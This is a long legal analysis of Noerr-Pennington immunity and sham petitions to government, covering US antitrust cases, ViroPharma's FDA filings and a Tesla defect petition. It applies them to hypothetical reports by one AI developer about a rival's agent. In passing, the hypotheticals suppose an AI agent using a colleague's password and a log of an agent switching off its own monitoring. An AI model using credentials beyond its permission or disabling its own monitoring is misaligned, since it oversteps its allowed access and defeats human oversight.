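In the U.S. Supreme Court case *California Motor Transport Co. v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), one group of trucking companies accused another of opposing nearly all of the first group's applications for operating rights. The accused companies had allegedly publicised this plan and set up a fund for it, to which each paid monthly in proportion to its income. A small company that expected a legal fight over every application might not apply at all.

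The Court said that the right to petition extends to agencies and courts, so a company may oppose a competitor's application there, but may not use this right to keep competitors from getting a fair hearing. The Court wrote that one baseless claim might go unnoticed, but a pattern of them could show that a company was abusing the process. Because the trial judge had dismissed the case before hearing any evidence, the Court sent it back for trial. Justice Potter Stewart agreed that the case should go to trial, but accused the majority of retreating from *Noerr*.

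The Court explained the exception more clearly in *City of Columbia v. Omni Outdoor Advertising* (1991). A company that controlled more than 95% of the billboard market in Columbia, South Carolina, had close ties to city officials. After a competitor, Omni, began putting up billboards, the city restricted new ones, which hurt Omni far more than the established company. A jury found that the company and the city had conspired.

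The Supreme Court held that the company was immune because it had wanted the restrictions and obtained them. A petition is a sham only if someone uses the process itself to harm a competitor, whatever the outcome. The Court gave the example of a company that files frivolous objections to a competitor's licence, expecting to lose, "simply in order to impose expense and delay". The Court also refused to make an exception for conspiracies with officials, since officials often agree to do what people ask.

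By this reasoning, if Ostrey wants officials to block Larkfield's agent, its report is not a sham, however selfish its reasons. If Ostrey expects officials to do nothing and files only to keep Larkfield's engineers busy before the launch, the report may be a sham. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which kind of report they were reading, because the form would look the same.

### The two-part sham test

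The test courts now use comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.* (1993). A Palm Springs resort hotel rented videodiscs to guests to watch in their rooms. Columbia and other film studios sued the hotel for copyright infringement, and the hotel said the suit was a sham meant to suppress competition. The studios lost the copyright case because the courts decided that showing a film in a hotel room was not a public performance.

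The Supreme Court still found the studios immune. They had probable cause to sue, because the law was unsettled and a reasonable copyright owner could have expected to win. The hotel wanted to investigate whether the studios had believed in their own case, but the Court held that their belief was irrelevant.

A court applying the test first asks whether the request was objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person in the same position could realistically have expected it to succeed. If a reasonable person could have, the request is immune and the court does not look at motive. If the request was baseless, the court then asks whether the company was trying to harm a competitor through the process rather than its result. Evidence of motive could include internal emails or signs that the company didn't care whether it won.

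A company that fails both parts of the test loses its immunity, but the other side must still prove an antitrust violation. If Ostrey acted alone, Larkfield would generally have to show that Ostrey had monopoly power or a dangerous chance of getting it. That would be difficult in a market where several developers sell similar agents.

The order of the questions protects honest reporters, because a company with a reasonable complaint can ask a court to end the case without a search through its emails. It also protects a hostile company that takes care to file a plausible complaint. In *Professional Real Estate Investors, Inc. v. Columbia Pictures Industries, Inc.*, Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought the majority had defined "baseless" too narrowly, because a suit with some small chance of success might still be one that no reasonable person would bring for its own sake.

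The test was written for lawsuits, and courts also apply it to complaints to agencies. It fits incident reports awkwardly because the filer may not request anything specific. A lawsuit succeeds if the court grants what the plaintiff requested, but a report that only requests that officials look at a transcript arguably succeeds when somebody reads it. A report is therefore harder to call baseless when its filer requests little.

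Companies also struggle to get such claims past the first stage of a lawsuit. JD Supra's *California District Court Grants Motion To Dismiss Antitrust Counterclaims Against Telecommunications Companies* describes a federal court's dismissal of such claims. It concludes that an accusation of weaponised litigation needs specific facts showing that the litigation was baseless. Larkfield would need such facts before it could make Ostrey hand over any documents.

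### When a company files again and again

The Supreme Court has never explained exactly how its 1993 test fits with its 1972 warning about patterns of baseless claims. For a series of filings, some federal appeals courts use a separate test, which asks whether the company had a policy of filing claims regardless of their merit in order to injure a competitor.

The best-known example is *USS-POSCO Industries v. Contra Costa County Building & Construction Trades Council*, which the federal appeals court for the western states decided in 1994. Building unions had brought or supported 29 legal actions in a dispute over a non-union contractor, and won 15. The court said the unions could not have won more than half if they had been filing without regard to merit, so they kept their immunity. In a 2013 labour case, the appeals court in Virginia let a similar claim go ahead over 14 legal actions,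 most of which the unions had lost or withdrawn.

Other judges have been more cautious. In 2017 the appeals court in Boston ruled that antitrust immunity protected 24 filings a cable company had made to oppose a telephone company's plan to offer television, because the telephone company had not shown that any of them was baseless.

The choice of test matters because a company can file many complaints that are each slightly better than baseless. Looking at them together can reveal that the company didn't care which were true. But someone may also keep reporting a fault because nobody has fixed it. Harry Markopolos, for example, repeatedly reported Bernard Madoff to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A fair test would have to treat new evidence on an old complaint differently from the same weak complaint sent again.

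### Lies told to an agency

The U.S. Supreme Court wrote in 1972 that misrepresentations "condoned in the political arena" lose protection when someone uses them in a case before an agency or court. In 1993 it expressly left open how far this rule extends. The sham test doesn't settle the question, because people who lie to the government usually want their request to succeed. A company that invents evidence to get a competitor's product banned wants the ban itself, and under *Omni* a request made for its outcome is not a sham.

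Federal appeals courts differ on how to treat false statements to government. In *Whelan v. Abell* (1995), the court in Washington refused to protect deliberately false accusations, including some made to securities regulators. In *Cheminor Drugs v. Ethyl Corporation* (1999), Ethyl had asked for trade protection against imported ibuprofen, and a foreign competitor accused it of giving false figures. The court in Philadelphia set the disputed figures aside, found that the rest of the petition had a reasonable basis, and held that Ethyl was immune.

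The same court went further that year in *Armstrong Surgical Center v. Armstrong County Memorial Hospital*. A hospital had allegedly lied to state health officials to stop a surgery centre from opening. The court held that the centre could not recover antitrust damages for the officials' decision, because the state had made it after its own inquiry. A company that lies to an agency may therefore have stronger immunity if the agency investigates carefully before acting.

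The kind of decision the agency is making also matters. Officials writing general rules expect one-sided arguments and can weigh them, but officials deciding whether one company broke the law need true facts. The FTC made a similar distinction in its case against Unocal, an oil company. It accused Unocal of telling California's air regulator that its research on cleaner petrol was free for anyone to use, while seeking patents that would let it charge other refiners. In 2004 the FTC refused to treat the alleged deception as automatically immune, even though the regulator was writing general rules. It considered how much discretion the officials had and how much they had to rely on the company's own facts. Unocal settled the next year and agreed not to enforce the patents.

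An AI authority that receives a log from a competitor relies heavily on the competitor's facts, at least until it can obtain the developer's records. By the FTC's reasoning, a false log should therefore get little protection, though the outcome could depend on which court hears the case.

### What counts as asking the government

Immunity covers requests to government, and a private organisation does not count as part of government just because officials usually adopt its advice. The Supreme Court decided this in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation v. Indian Head* (1988). A private fire safety association published a model electrical code that many states and cities made law. Indian Head made plastic conduit (the tubing that protects electrical wires) and proposed that the code allow it. Makers of steel conduit recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its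 annual meeting. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

The steel companies argued that they had influenced the code in order to influence legislators. The Court held that they were not immune, because the association's members had financial interests and no duty to the public. The companies had harmed Indian Head in the market through the association's private decision. AI companies are in a similar position when they write safety standards together. If Ostrey packed an industry committee to get Larkfield's agent labelled unsafe, it could not rely on *Noerr* merely because officials often followed the committee's advice.

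A report made directly to officials is easier to defend. In *Forro Precision v. IBM* (1982), IBM told the police that it suspected a theft of trade secrets, the police searched a parts maker's premises, and the parts maker sued IBM. The Ninth Circuit held that immunity covers information people give the police. By the same reasoning, immunity would probably cover a report about a dangerous AI model.

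It is less clear whether the immunity covers filings that the law requires. In *Litton Systems v. AT&T* (1983), the appeals court in New York refused to protect a schedule of terms that AT&T had to file with the communications regulator. The terms required customers to lease a special device to connect another manufacturer's telephone equipment. The court reasoned that AT&T had made a business decision, and that filing the terms did not make them a request for government action. In 2002, a New York judge applied this reasoning to Bristol-Myers Squibb's listing of a patent with the FDA, because the agency recorded such listings without judging them.

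For AI, this uncertainty mainly affects self-reports. No state law makes Ostrey report Larkfield's incidents, so a report about Larkfield is voluntary. But suppose someone steals the weights of Ostrey's model and the theft leads to an injury. Ostrey must report this, and it might use the report to blame Larkfield. A court could treat only the accusation as petitioning, because Ostrey had to report the theft but chose to accuse Larkfield. If courts denied immunity to required reports entirely, honest companies could face a penalty for staying silent and an antitrust suit for reporting.

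A case from 2026 concerns complaints to a private company. The social media company X accuses music publishers and their trade association of a conspiracy involving copyright notices. In a brief filed in April, *X Corp vs NMPA* (2026), the publishers argue that Noerr-Pennington immunity protects their copyright enforcement. Courts have often protected letters that threaten a lawsuit, since people usually send one before suing. If the publishers' argument succeeds, Ostrey might try to extend it to a warning to the cloud company that hosts Larkfield's agent. But a safety warning would have a weaker claim to immunity with no planned lawsuit or official complaint behind it.

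### Three reports by Ostrey about Larkfield

Suppose first that Ostrey records Larkfield's agent using a colleague's password and sends California officials the full, accurate transcript. An internal Ostrey email reads, "This should kill their launch." Ostrey is almost certainly immune, because a reasonable company could expect officials to take an interest in the transcript. A court would therefore not consider the email.

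Larkfield's best argument would be that the event falls far below California's threshold for a critical safety incident. That argument would have some force if Ostrey had told officials that the event met the threshold. But if Ostrey only described what happened and left officials to classify it, the report would be hard to call baseless. Companies that want to keep their immunity therefore have a reason to describe events plainly, which would also help the officials who read the reports.

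Now suppose Ostrey invents a log in which Larkfield's agent switches off its own monitoring. Ostrey could argue that its report resembles the railroads' deceptive campaign in *Noerr*, because the state office holds no hearings and decides nothing. The comparison is weak because the report states facts to officials who are applying a specific law. It would be weaker still at a hearing on whether to suspend Larkfield's model, a procedure the FRONTIER Act would create. A court that followed *Cheminor* would disregard the false log and find nothing else to support the report.

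Ostrey would probably lose its immunity, but Larkfield might still not win. Larkfield would have to prove that the log was fake, which could be difficult without its own tamper-resistant records, and that Ostrey had enough market power to violate antitrust law. When a company of ordinary size lies, defamation or criminal law may be the more realistic remedy.

Finally, suppose Ostrey files forty reports in a year. Each contains a real transcript of something minor, such as an agent opening the wrong folder, and officials follow up on two. Individually, many of the reports would probably pass as weak but not baseless. A court that looked at the whole series could compare Ostrey's success rate of 5% (2 of 40) with the unions' 52% (15 of 29). It would also ask whether Ostrey checked the reports before filing them, and an instruction to staff to file one every week would be damaging evidence.

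The potential damages are another reason to judge the reports as a series. If each report cost Larkfield $50,000 to answer, a successful suit over one report would bring at most $150,000 after tripling, much less than an antitrust suit usually costs. A suit over all forty would bring up to $6 million. If Larkfield had to prove each report baseless, it would have little reason to sue, even though the total harm was large.

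### The 2026 suit over slowing AI development

The doctrine may also matter in a suit that four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini filed in a federal court in northern California on 18 September 2026. They accuse the four companies that make these products of agreeing to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They seek to represent subscribers across the country.

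Most of the alleged coordination took place on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for companies to cooperate on slowing down, and leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed that day. The suit also cites a July statement, signed by senior employees of several AI companies, asking the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development.

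There are no news reports of the companies invoking Noerr-Pennington immunity or asking the court to dismiss the case, though they may have done so in filings that went unreported. The subscribers seem to have prepared for this defence. They say they object only to a private agreement, not to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption, or to any company deciding on its own to slow down.

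The July statement was a request to government, so the companies should not be liable for making it, but *Pennington* may let the subscribers use it as evidence of what the companies intended. In the essay, Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, which immunity would cover, but he also urged other companies to cooperate. The subscribers would also have to prove that the public replies amounted to an agreement, which may be harder than proving anything about immunity.

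Companies could not make an agreement among themselves immune by saying that they also wanted a law. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal even though it targeted the government. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that courts could treat a formal agreement to pause as an automatically illegal limit on output. But obeying a law that required a pause would not be a conspiracy.

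The same distinction would apply to joint safety reports. Ostrey and two other developers could together ask officials to investigate Larkfield. But if they also agreed not to do business with Larkfield until officials had cleared it, *Noerr* would not protect that agreement.

Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes a similar reaction from the administration to the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators. Such suspicion is a good reason to examine the proposal closely, but it does not make the requests illegal, because *Noerr* protects insincere requests too.

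Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption for safety cooperation, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. That concern would apply to a shared AI reporting standard if the companies that wrote it chose tests that their own models passed.

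### What immunity does not protect

Noerr-Pennington immunity is mainly a defence to antitrust claims, and it does not make lying to officials legal. Under a federal statute, knowingly and wilfully giving the federal government materially false information on a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Ostrey's staff could face prosecution for sending an invented log to a federal agency. Reports to a state agency generally fall under state law, which varies.

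Larkfield can't bring a criminal case itself, and prosecutors have to prove that the reporter knew the statement was false. That requirement protects a researcher who made an honest mistake, but it also leaves Larkfield with little help against Ostrey's selective but accurate report.

The right to petition doesn't always prevent a civil suit over a false accusation either. In *McDonald v. Smith* (1985), a man wrote to President Reagan to oppose a candidate for federal prosecutor, and the candidate sued him for libel. The Supreme Court held that the right to petition did not give the letter writer absolute immunity. But some courts have applied Noerr-Pennington to claims beyond antitrust, such as interference with business, and many states have other rules that protect complaints to officials. Larkfield's chances would depend on where it sued and whether it could prove a deliberate lie.

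Immunity also doesn't require an agency to investigate a complaint, or even to answer it. The Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that people have no constitutional right to make officials listen. An AI authority can therefore ask for evidence, put the most serious reports first and set aside repeats, as long as it follows its own statute and treats reporters fairly. It can give a report low priority without first proving that the report is a sham.

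Section 505(q) shows that Congress can impose much stricter conditions on filing than antitrust law does. In *Empirical Evidence of Drug Companies Using Citizen Petitions to Hold Off Competition*, Feldman, Gray and Ashkenazi mention an outright ban on competitors' petitions against generics as one possible response to abuse. A ban on competitors' reports about AI would be harder to defend under the First Amendment than a rule requiring evidence.

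The immunity is also an American rule, and European competition law can punish a dominant company for misleading officials. In 2012 the EU's highest court upheld a €52.5 million fine against the drug company AstraZeneca, partly because it had given patent offices misleading information to extend its protection against generics. If Ostrey were dominant in its market, it could face a similar case over a misleading complaint to the AI Office.

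### Whether the immunity should be narrower

Strong immunity is justified mainly because officials need to hear from people with something to gain. Antitrust suits are expensive to defend even when they fail, and the threat of triple damages could silence a small developer that had found a danger in the model of a large company with more money for lawyers. Making immunity depend on motive would worsen this problem, since almost every competitor has a selfish one. Justice Stewart thought in 1972 that even the Court's exception for patterns of claims threatened the right to petition.

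Critics reply that the current test protects too much. A company can have nearly every request denied, as drug companies have at the FDA, and still be immune if each request was arguable. In 2006 the FTC's staff recommended that courts deny protection to three kinds of conduct outside politics: filings that officials accept without exercising judgement, deliberate misrepresentations, and repeated petitions made without regard to their merits. Under each proposal, a single honest report by a competitor could still be immune.

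The case for narrowing the immunity is strongest for deliberate lies. Officials learn nothing useful from an invented log, and a court can usually test whether someone made it up without deciding how serious a fault must be to be worth reporting. Honest reporters would still face some risk, because an accused company could allege fraud whenever it disagreed with a report. Courts could reduce that risk by requiring specific evidence of the lie before letting the case proceed. Repeated reports are harder to deal with, since they can reflect either harassment or persistence.

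Even a narrower immunity would do little about a report timed to spoil a launch, because lawsuits take too long. The Pennsylvania truckers sued the railroads in 1953, and their case was not finally decided until 1961. Larkfield's two weeks would end long before a judge decided whether Ostrey's report was a sham. An authority can check the log within the two weeks, if it has the staff and access to Larkfield's records.

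## ViroPharma's filings on Vancocin and the difficulty of proving a sham

In February 2017 the FTC sued the drug company ViroPharma for abusing the FDA's petition process (*FTC v. Shire ViroPharma*). This was apparently the first such suit, according to Tyler (2020). The FTC accused ViroPharma of making 46 filings to keep generic versions of the antibiotic Vancocin off the market. The FTC had the company's internal emails, a unanimous vote by independent experts against the company's position, and an FDA ruling that its scientific arguments lacked merit. But the FTC sued almost five years after the last filing and lost for that reason. No court ever decided whether the filings were a sham.

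### An old drug with no patent

Vancocin capsules treat a severe and sometimes fatal bowel infection. Eli Lilly developed them for patients who could not stand the taste of the liquid version. The FDA approved them in 1986 without a trial on sick patients. Lilly had shown in the laboratory that the capsules dissolved quickly, and in a test on 12 healthy people that little or none of the drug entered the blood.

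ViroPharma, a small company that had never made a profit, bought the capsules in November 2004, and they were its only source of revenue until 2009. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Injunctive and Other Equitable Relief*, a consultant recommended several price increases and observed that patients taking the drug by mouth "need it". By 2011, the average wholesale price of the smaller capsule had risen from $6.38 to $24.61, and annual US sales had grown from about $40 million in 2003 to almost $300 million.

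No patent protected Vancocin. The main obstacle to competitors was the FDA's recommendation that generic companies run expensive trials on sick patients, which Lilly had not had to do. In February 2006 the FDA told Akorn, a generic manufacturer, that laboratory tests of how the capsules dissolved would be enough.

### Forty-six filings

ViroPharma petitioned the FDA on 17 March 2006 to hold back approval of any generic version of Vancocin. It argued that laboratory tests were unsuitable for this drug and promised to send scientific evidence "shortly". In June it sent arguments but no clinical data. It said that a diseased bowel might change how a generic capsule dissolved, that some patients might absorb the drug into their blood, and that Vancocin itself didn't meet one definition of a fast-dissolving drug.

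The company knew this was weak. Nicholas Fleischer, a former head of the FDA division that dealt with such tests, had advised ViroPharma in 2005 that it could not persuade the agency without clinical data. In March 2007 ViroPharma told the FDA that it had begun a study comparing diseased and healthy bowels. It later abandoned the study without telling the agency or sending any results.

The FTC's total of 46 consists of 24 filings on the petition (the original and 23 additions), 18 public comments, an application to change the drug's label, and three lawsuits against the FDA. This total makes the campaign look somewhat larger than it was because, from March 2009, ViroPharma generally submitted the same paper both as an addition to its petition and as a public comment, and the FTC counted each copy. Without the duplicates, the FDA received about 29 different documents, which is still a large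 number for one drug.

ViroPharma made many of its filings when a generic seemed close. It had known since 2004 that Vancocin contained an undisclosed inactive ingredient, but it first raised this in March 2009, one day before the FDA stopped taking comments on its testing advice. In April 2010 the company heard that Akorn expected to have its generic ready by the 27th. On the 23rd ViroPharma filed the label application and claimed that this entitled it to three years without generic competition, a claim it had described to its board as a "long shot".

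In June 2006 one of its consultants gave ViroPharma a plan that listed petitions and lawsuits among the "tactics" for slowing generic approvals. Two years later a consulting firm told the company that the FDA's clinical experts had already rejected ViroPharma's arguments, and that the undecided petition was the only thing holding up a generic.

### The FDA's answer and the cost of waiting

In August 2009 the FDA presented its testing advice at a meeting of 16 outside experts, who all voted for it. Ciaran Kelly, who spoke for ViroPharma at the meeting, wrote afterwards that the company had no answer to one of the FDA's points "except doubt and uncertainty". ViroPharma then made 23 more filings. Two of them contained more than 100 detailed questions for the agency, including questions about which officials decided whom to consult. The FDA later called such questions an improper use of the petition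 process.

The FDA rejected ViroPharma's scientific arguments on 9 April 2012 and approved three generic versions of Vancocin the same day. Karst (2012), whose law firm represented Akorn, wrote in *FDA Denies ViroPharma Citizen Petition and Approves Generic VANCOCIN* that the reply might be the longest the agency had ever given to a petition. ViroPharma sued four days later, but a judge refused to suspend the approvals. Within three months the company had lost almost 70% of its unit sales.

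The petition had been open for just over six years, and Akorn's application for more than five. The Third Circuit's *Fed. Trade Comm'n v. Shire Viropharma, Inc* (2019) says that the FDA at that time automatically suspended approval of a generic when a brand company petitioned. The FTC more cautiously says that the FDA generally resolved objections before approving a generic or on the same day. Section 505(q), the 2007 law against such delays, did not apply because ViroPharma had filed its original petition before the law took effect.

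The evidence that the petition caused a delay is unusually direct. In July 2010 an FDA employee told Akorn that its application was ready but that the agency had to resolve ViroPharma's filings first, which suggests a delay of about 21 months. The FDA was partly responsible because it took 32 months after the experts' vote to answer the petition, although ViroPharma kept submitting more material for it to address.

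The FTC alleged that the delay cost patients and other buyers hundreds of millions of dollars, but its complaint contains no calculation. At the 2011 rate, Vancocin sales over 21 months would come to about $525 million. Three months after generics arrived, the average price had fallen 17%, which would have saved buyers about $89 million on those sales. To reach the FTC's figure, one has to assume that prices would have kept falling, as they usually do when several generics compete, or that generics could have arrived before July 2010.

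### Could the FTC have proved a sham?

A court would first have asked whether any reasonable company could have expected the filings to succeed. ViroPharma's best argument concerned the first petition, which asked the FDA to keep a recommendation that the agency had just dropped. The FDA also changed its advice in December 2008, accepting laboratory tests alone only if a generic had the same ingredients as Vancocin in the same amounts. Shire (2017), which by then owned ViroPharma, emphasised that the agency had gone back to requiring tests on people in some cases.

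The FTC conceded that publishing and elaborating this advice might count as a success for ViroPharma. But the company kept asking for trials on patients for every generic, and the FDA never agreed. The FDA also needed six years, an expert meeting and 85 pages to reject the petition, which makes it harder to argue that nobody could have taken it seriously.

The filings after August 2009 are much harder to defend. By then ViroPharma had lost the vote 16 to 0, and two of its own consultants had blamed the loss on the lack of data. It kept repeating the same objections without clinical data, and it sued over the FDA's testing advice for Precose, a diabetes drug it did not make or sell. The courts dismissed that suit because ViroPharma had no stake in it.

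The FTC asked the district court to judge the filings as a series made without regard to merit. The court rejected ViroPharma's defence of antitrust immunity at this early stage, as Dechert's *The Third Circuit Clips the Federal Trade Commission’s Wings* (2019) notes. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a case assumes the allegations are true, so the FTC would still have had to prove them at trial.

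### Why the FTC lost

The FTC sued under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go directly to a federal court when it has reason to believe that a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. Congress added this power in 1973 so that the FTC could stop harmful conduct quickly, without waiting for its administrative process to finish.

When the FTC brought charges in 2017, it had no ongoing conduct to stop. ViroPharma made its last filing in April 2012. Shire bought the company in January 2014 and sold Vancocin that August for $11 million, according to The Pharma Letter's *FTC charges Shire ViroPharma with abusing government processes to delay generics* (2017). Shire (2017) said it had played no role in the petitions. Anyone who owned ViroPharma shares during the campaign could have sold them to Shire by then, in a deal worth $4.2 billion.

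*Court Dismisses FTC's Citizen Petition Complaint Against Shire* (Brennan, 2018) reported that the district court dismissed the complaint in March 2018 but left the FTC free to amend it. The FTC appealed instead, arguing that a past violation and a reasonable likelihood of another were enough. The Third Circuit disagreed in February 2019. It found the FTC's claims about future conduct "woefully inadequate" because the complaint alleged no sham petitions during the five-year gap and no plan to file any about Cinryze, the only other drug it named.

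The judges did not rule on whether the filings were a sham, but they warned the FTC about bringing such cases late. CA3blog's *New opinion* quotes them as writing that using section 13(b) against long-past petitions could discourage people from petitioning lawfully.

The FTC did not seek further review. Thomas (2019) points out in *Third Circuit Hands the FTC a Stunning Loss* that the agency could still use its administrative process for old violations, but that process leads mainly to an order to stop. Tyler explains that suing earlier would also be difficult, because if a petition is still open, the FTC may have to prove it is a sham before the FDA has said whether it has any merit.

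Investors reached a settlement with ViroPharma, but patients and insurers do not seem to have brought an antitrust suit over the delay. In May 2012 the law firm Berger & Montague (2012) sued the company on behalf of investors who had bought its securities in the four months before the generics were approved. The investors said ViroPharma had misled them into believing it had secured three years without generic competition. They agreed to settle for $8 million in April 2015, according to Law360's *CASTRO v. VIROPHARMA INCORPORATED et al*.

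### How other sham cases ended

Buyers who sue for damages do not have to show an ongoing violation, the requirement that defeated the FTC. They still have to prove that the petition was a sham and that it delayed a generic.

In March 2005, Sanofi-Aventis petitioned the FDA to make companies planning generic versions of the arthritis drug Arava show that five of their 20 mg tablets worked like one 100 mg Arava tablet. Patients often started treatment with the 100 mg tablet, which the generic companies did not plan to sell. The FDA refused in September and approved several generics the same day. A drug wholesaler sued Sanofi over the petition in 2007, but in late 2008 a New York jury found for Sanofi because the FDA's refusal had not been enough to convince it that the petition was a sham.

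In *Tyco Healthcare v. Mutual Pharmaceutical*, Tyco, which sold the sleeping pill Restoril, sued Mutual for patent infringement over its generic version, and Mutual responded with an antitrust claim. In August 2009, just after losing the argument about infringement, Tyco petitioned the FDA for stricter tests of generic versions. The FDA approved Mutual's drug the next month and rejected the petition early in 2010. A trial judge dismissed Mutual's claim that the petition was a sham, but in 2014 the Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, revived the claim because the facts were in dispute. Five years after the petition was filed, the companies still did not know whether it was a sham or had delayed the generic.

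The FTC came closest to success in a case about patent lawsuits. In 2011, AbbVie and a partner sued Teva and Perrigo for infringing a patent on AndroGel, a testosterone gel. Such a suit can delay FDA approval of a generic for up to 30 months, even if it has no merit. The FTC sued AbbVie and its partner in 2014, and a judge later found both of their suits to be shams and ordered them to give up $448 million in profits.

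In September 2020 the Third Circuit upheld the finding that the suit against Perrigo was a sham, but not the same finding about the suit against Teva. AbbVie could not reasonably have expected to beat Perrigo, because Perrigo used an ingredient that the patent's owners had given up claiming to get the patent. The trial judge had no email admitting bad faith, so inferred it from what the companies' experienced patent lawyers must have known. But the Third Circuit cancelled the whole payment because section 13(b) allows injunctions and does not mention money. The Supreme Court adopted the same reading in another case in 2021.

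Some buyers have obtained money through settlements. Starting in 2004, GlaxoSmithKline (GSK) filed petitions against generic versions of Flonase, a nasal spray, and buyers claimed the petitions were shams. After a judge refused to end the case without a trial, GSK agreed to pay $150 million to wholesalers and others who had bought the drug directly from it. The court approved the settlement in 2013.

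GSK also faced claims over the antidepressant Wellbutrin XL, partly about a petition its partner Biovail filed in 2005. Biovail settled with direct buyers for $37.5 million, but GSK kept litigating. Justia's *In re* (2017) recounts that a trial judge found too little evidence that GSK's patent suits were shams or that a settlement with competitors had delayed the generic. The Third Circuit upheld the judgment for GSK in 2017.

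| Drug | Challenged conduct began | Result | Time to result | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vancocin | 2006 | FTC's case dismissed, 2019 | 13 years | None to buyers |
| Arava | 2005 | Jury found for Sanofi, 2008 | Under 4 years | None |
| Restoril | 2009 | Claim sent back to trial court, 2014 | 5 years | None at that stage |
| AndroGel | 2011 | One of two suits held a sham, 2020 | 9 years | $448 million award cancelled |
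| Flonase | 2004 | Settlement, 2013 | 9 years | $150 million to direct buyers |
| Wellbutrin XL | 2005 | Biovail settled; judgment for GSK upheld, 2017 | 12 years | $37.5 million from Biovail to direct buyers |

These six cases are a small and uneven sample, because companies and buyers rarely litigate over a petition that caused little delay. But the payments in them all came from companies that preferred to settle, and none resulted from a court decision that a petition to the FDA was a sham.

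### Whether late liability deters

A company can be deterred by a payment that is years away if the payment is large and likely enough. Suppose a petition brings a company a certain gain, and its customers lose the same amount. If they sue and win, they recover three times their loss. The company breaks even when

chance of paying × 3 × gain = gain × (1 + interest rate)^years.

If the company had to pay immediately, a one-in-three chance of losing would cancel the benefit. If it paid seven years later and earned 8% a year in the meantime, the chance would have to be about 57%. A company that only has to return its gain, as the FTC wanted from ViroPharma, profits even if it is certain to lose, because it keeps seven years of earnings on the money.

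This leaves out legal fees, bad publicity and managers' time, which may worry a company more than a distant judgment. The Flonase settlement is the best evidence that such suits can be expensive. Lawyers for other drug companies will have noticed it, and they may have talked clients out of filing weak petitions, which would leave no public record.

That effect is hard to find in the figures. Feldman and colleagues compared petitions from before and after the 2007 reform. Before the reform, companies filed 28 of 69 petitions (41%) within 18 months of the generic's approval. Afterwards, they filed 50 of 89 (56%) that late. Buyers brought the Arava, Flonase and Wellbutrin XL suits in 2007 and 2008, so late petitions became more common just as the threat of damages became more visible.

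That comparison is weak evidence against deterrence. The reform also made the FDA answer petitions faster, which could by itself have shortened the time between a petition and an approval. The data end in 2012, before the Flonase settlement and the FTC's suit against ViroPharma. The later fall in petitions is also hard to interpret, because it coincided with the FDA's 2019 guidance.

In its warning, the Third Circuit assumes that late liability deters people, including some with a good reason to petition. An honest company may be easier to deter than a dishonest one. ViroPharma forecast that it would lose about half its Vancocin revenue in the first year of generic competition, so it could have paid for a great deal of litigation out of the revenue it kept while generics stayed off the market. A small AI developer reporting a larger competitor would have no such profit to draw on.

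An authority can do more while a report is still open. The FDA could have set ViroPharma a deadline in 2006 for the evidence it had promised, then ruled on what it had received and treated anything later as a new petition. If Ostrey tells officials that test logs will follow, they can set a deadline a few days away and close the report if nothing arrives. They should reopen it if real logs arrive later.

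## Reports by short sellers: Tesla and Cassava Sciences

Short sellers borrow a company's shares, sell them, and profit if they can buy them back for less. A short seller who reports a company to a regulator therefore has a financial interest in the report, much like a competitor. In 2019 one short seller asked the US road safety agency to recall every Tesla, and in 2021 others asked the FDA to halt trials of an Alzheimer's drug developed by Cassava Sciences. The road safety agency examined data from the cars and rejected the Tesla report. Securities regulators later confirmed an important part of the Cassava report, but some of its other allegations remain unproven.

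### The petition to recall every Tesla

Anyone can ask the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to investigate a possible vehicle defect. In September 2019, Brian Sparks wrote to the agency about sudden unintended acceleration in Teslas, in which the car speeds up without the driver intending it. NHTSA did not accept a petition from Sparks as valid until December, because the first letter lacked the required name and address. Petitioners do not have to declare a financial interest, and Sparks's cover letter did not mention one. Insurance Journal's *Tesla Pushes Back on Call for Probe; Denies Unintended Acceleration in Vehicles* (2020) reported in January that Sparks was shorting Tesla.

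Sparks (2019), in *Motor Vehicle Defect Petition to Recall All Tesla Vehicles*, compared complaints of unintended acceleration in NHTSA's public database. Tesla owners had filed 109 over about 757,000 vehicle-years (a vehicle-year is one car in use for one year), or 14.4 per 100,000 vehicle-years. Owners of a comparison group of other models had filed 41 over about 4.17 million vehicle-years, or just under one per 100,000.

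A defect was only one possible explanation for a gap that large. Publicity about Tesla could have prompted more owners to complain, and drivers new to electric cars might have pressed the wrong pedal more often. Sparks had also chosen the comparison models.

Sparks argued that Tesla had the data to settle the question and was refusing to share it. Some owners had reason to distrust what the company told them. One owner in Florida complained that a Tesla manager first said the car had reached 20 mph with the accelerator at 87%, and that the company then wrote in a letter that it had reached 14 mph with the accelerator at 100%.

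NHTSA opened its review on 13 January 2020. A week later, Tesla replied in a blog post that the petition was "completely false and was brought by a Tesla short-seller" (quoted in Fox Business, *Tesla fires back at 'sudden acceleration' accusations*, 2020).

### What the cars had recorded

The petition began with 127 complaints, which described 110 crashes and 52 injuries, according to NHTSA. Sparks kept adding more, and the total reached 232. According to NHTSA's *Denial of Motor Vehicle Defect Petition* (2021), investigators looked at 217 crashes, including 14 that Sparks had not submitted, and reviewed recorded data from 118.

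A Tesla keeps two records of a crash. Its log stores readings such as speed and pedal position about once a second. A separate event data recorder stores speed five times a second just before an impact. Investigators compared the two, and sometimes also had video.

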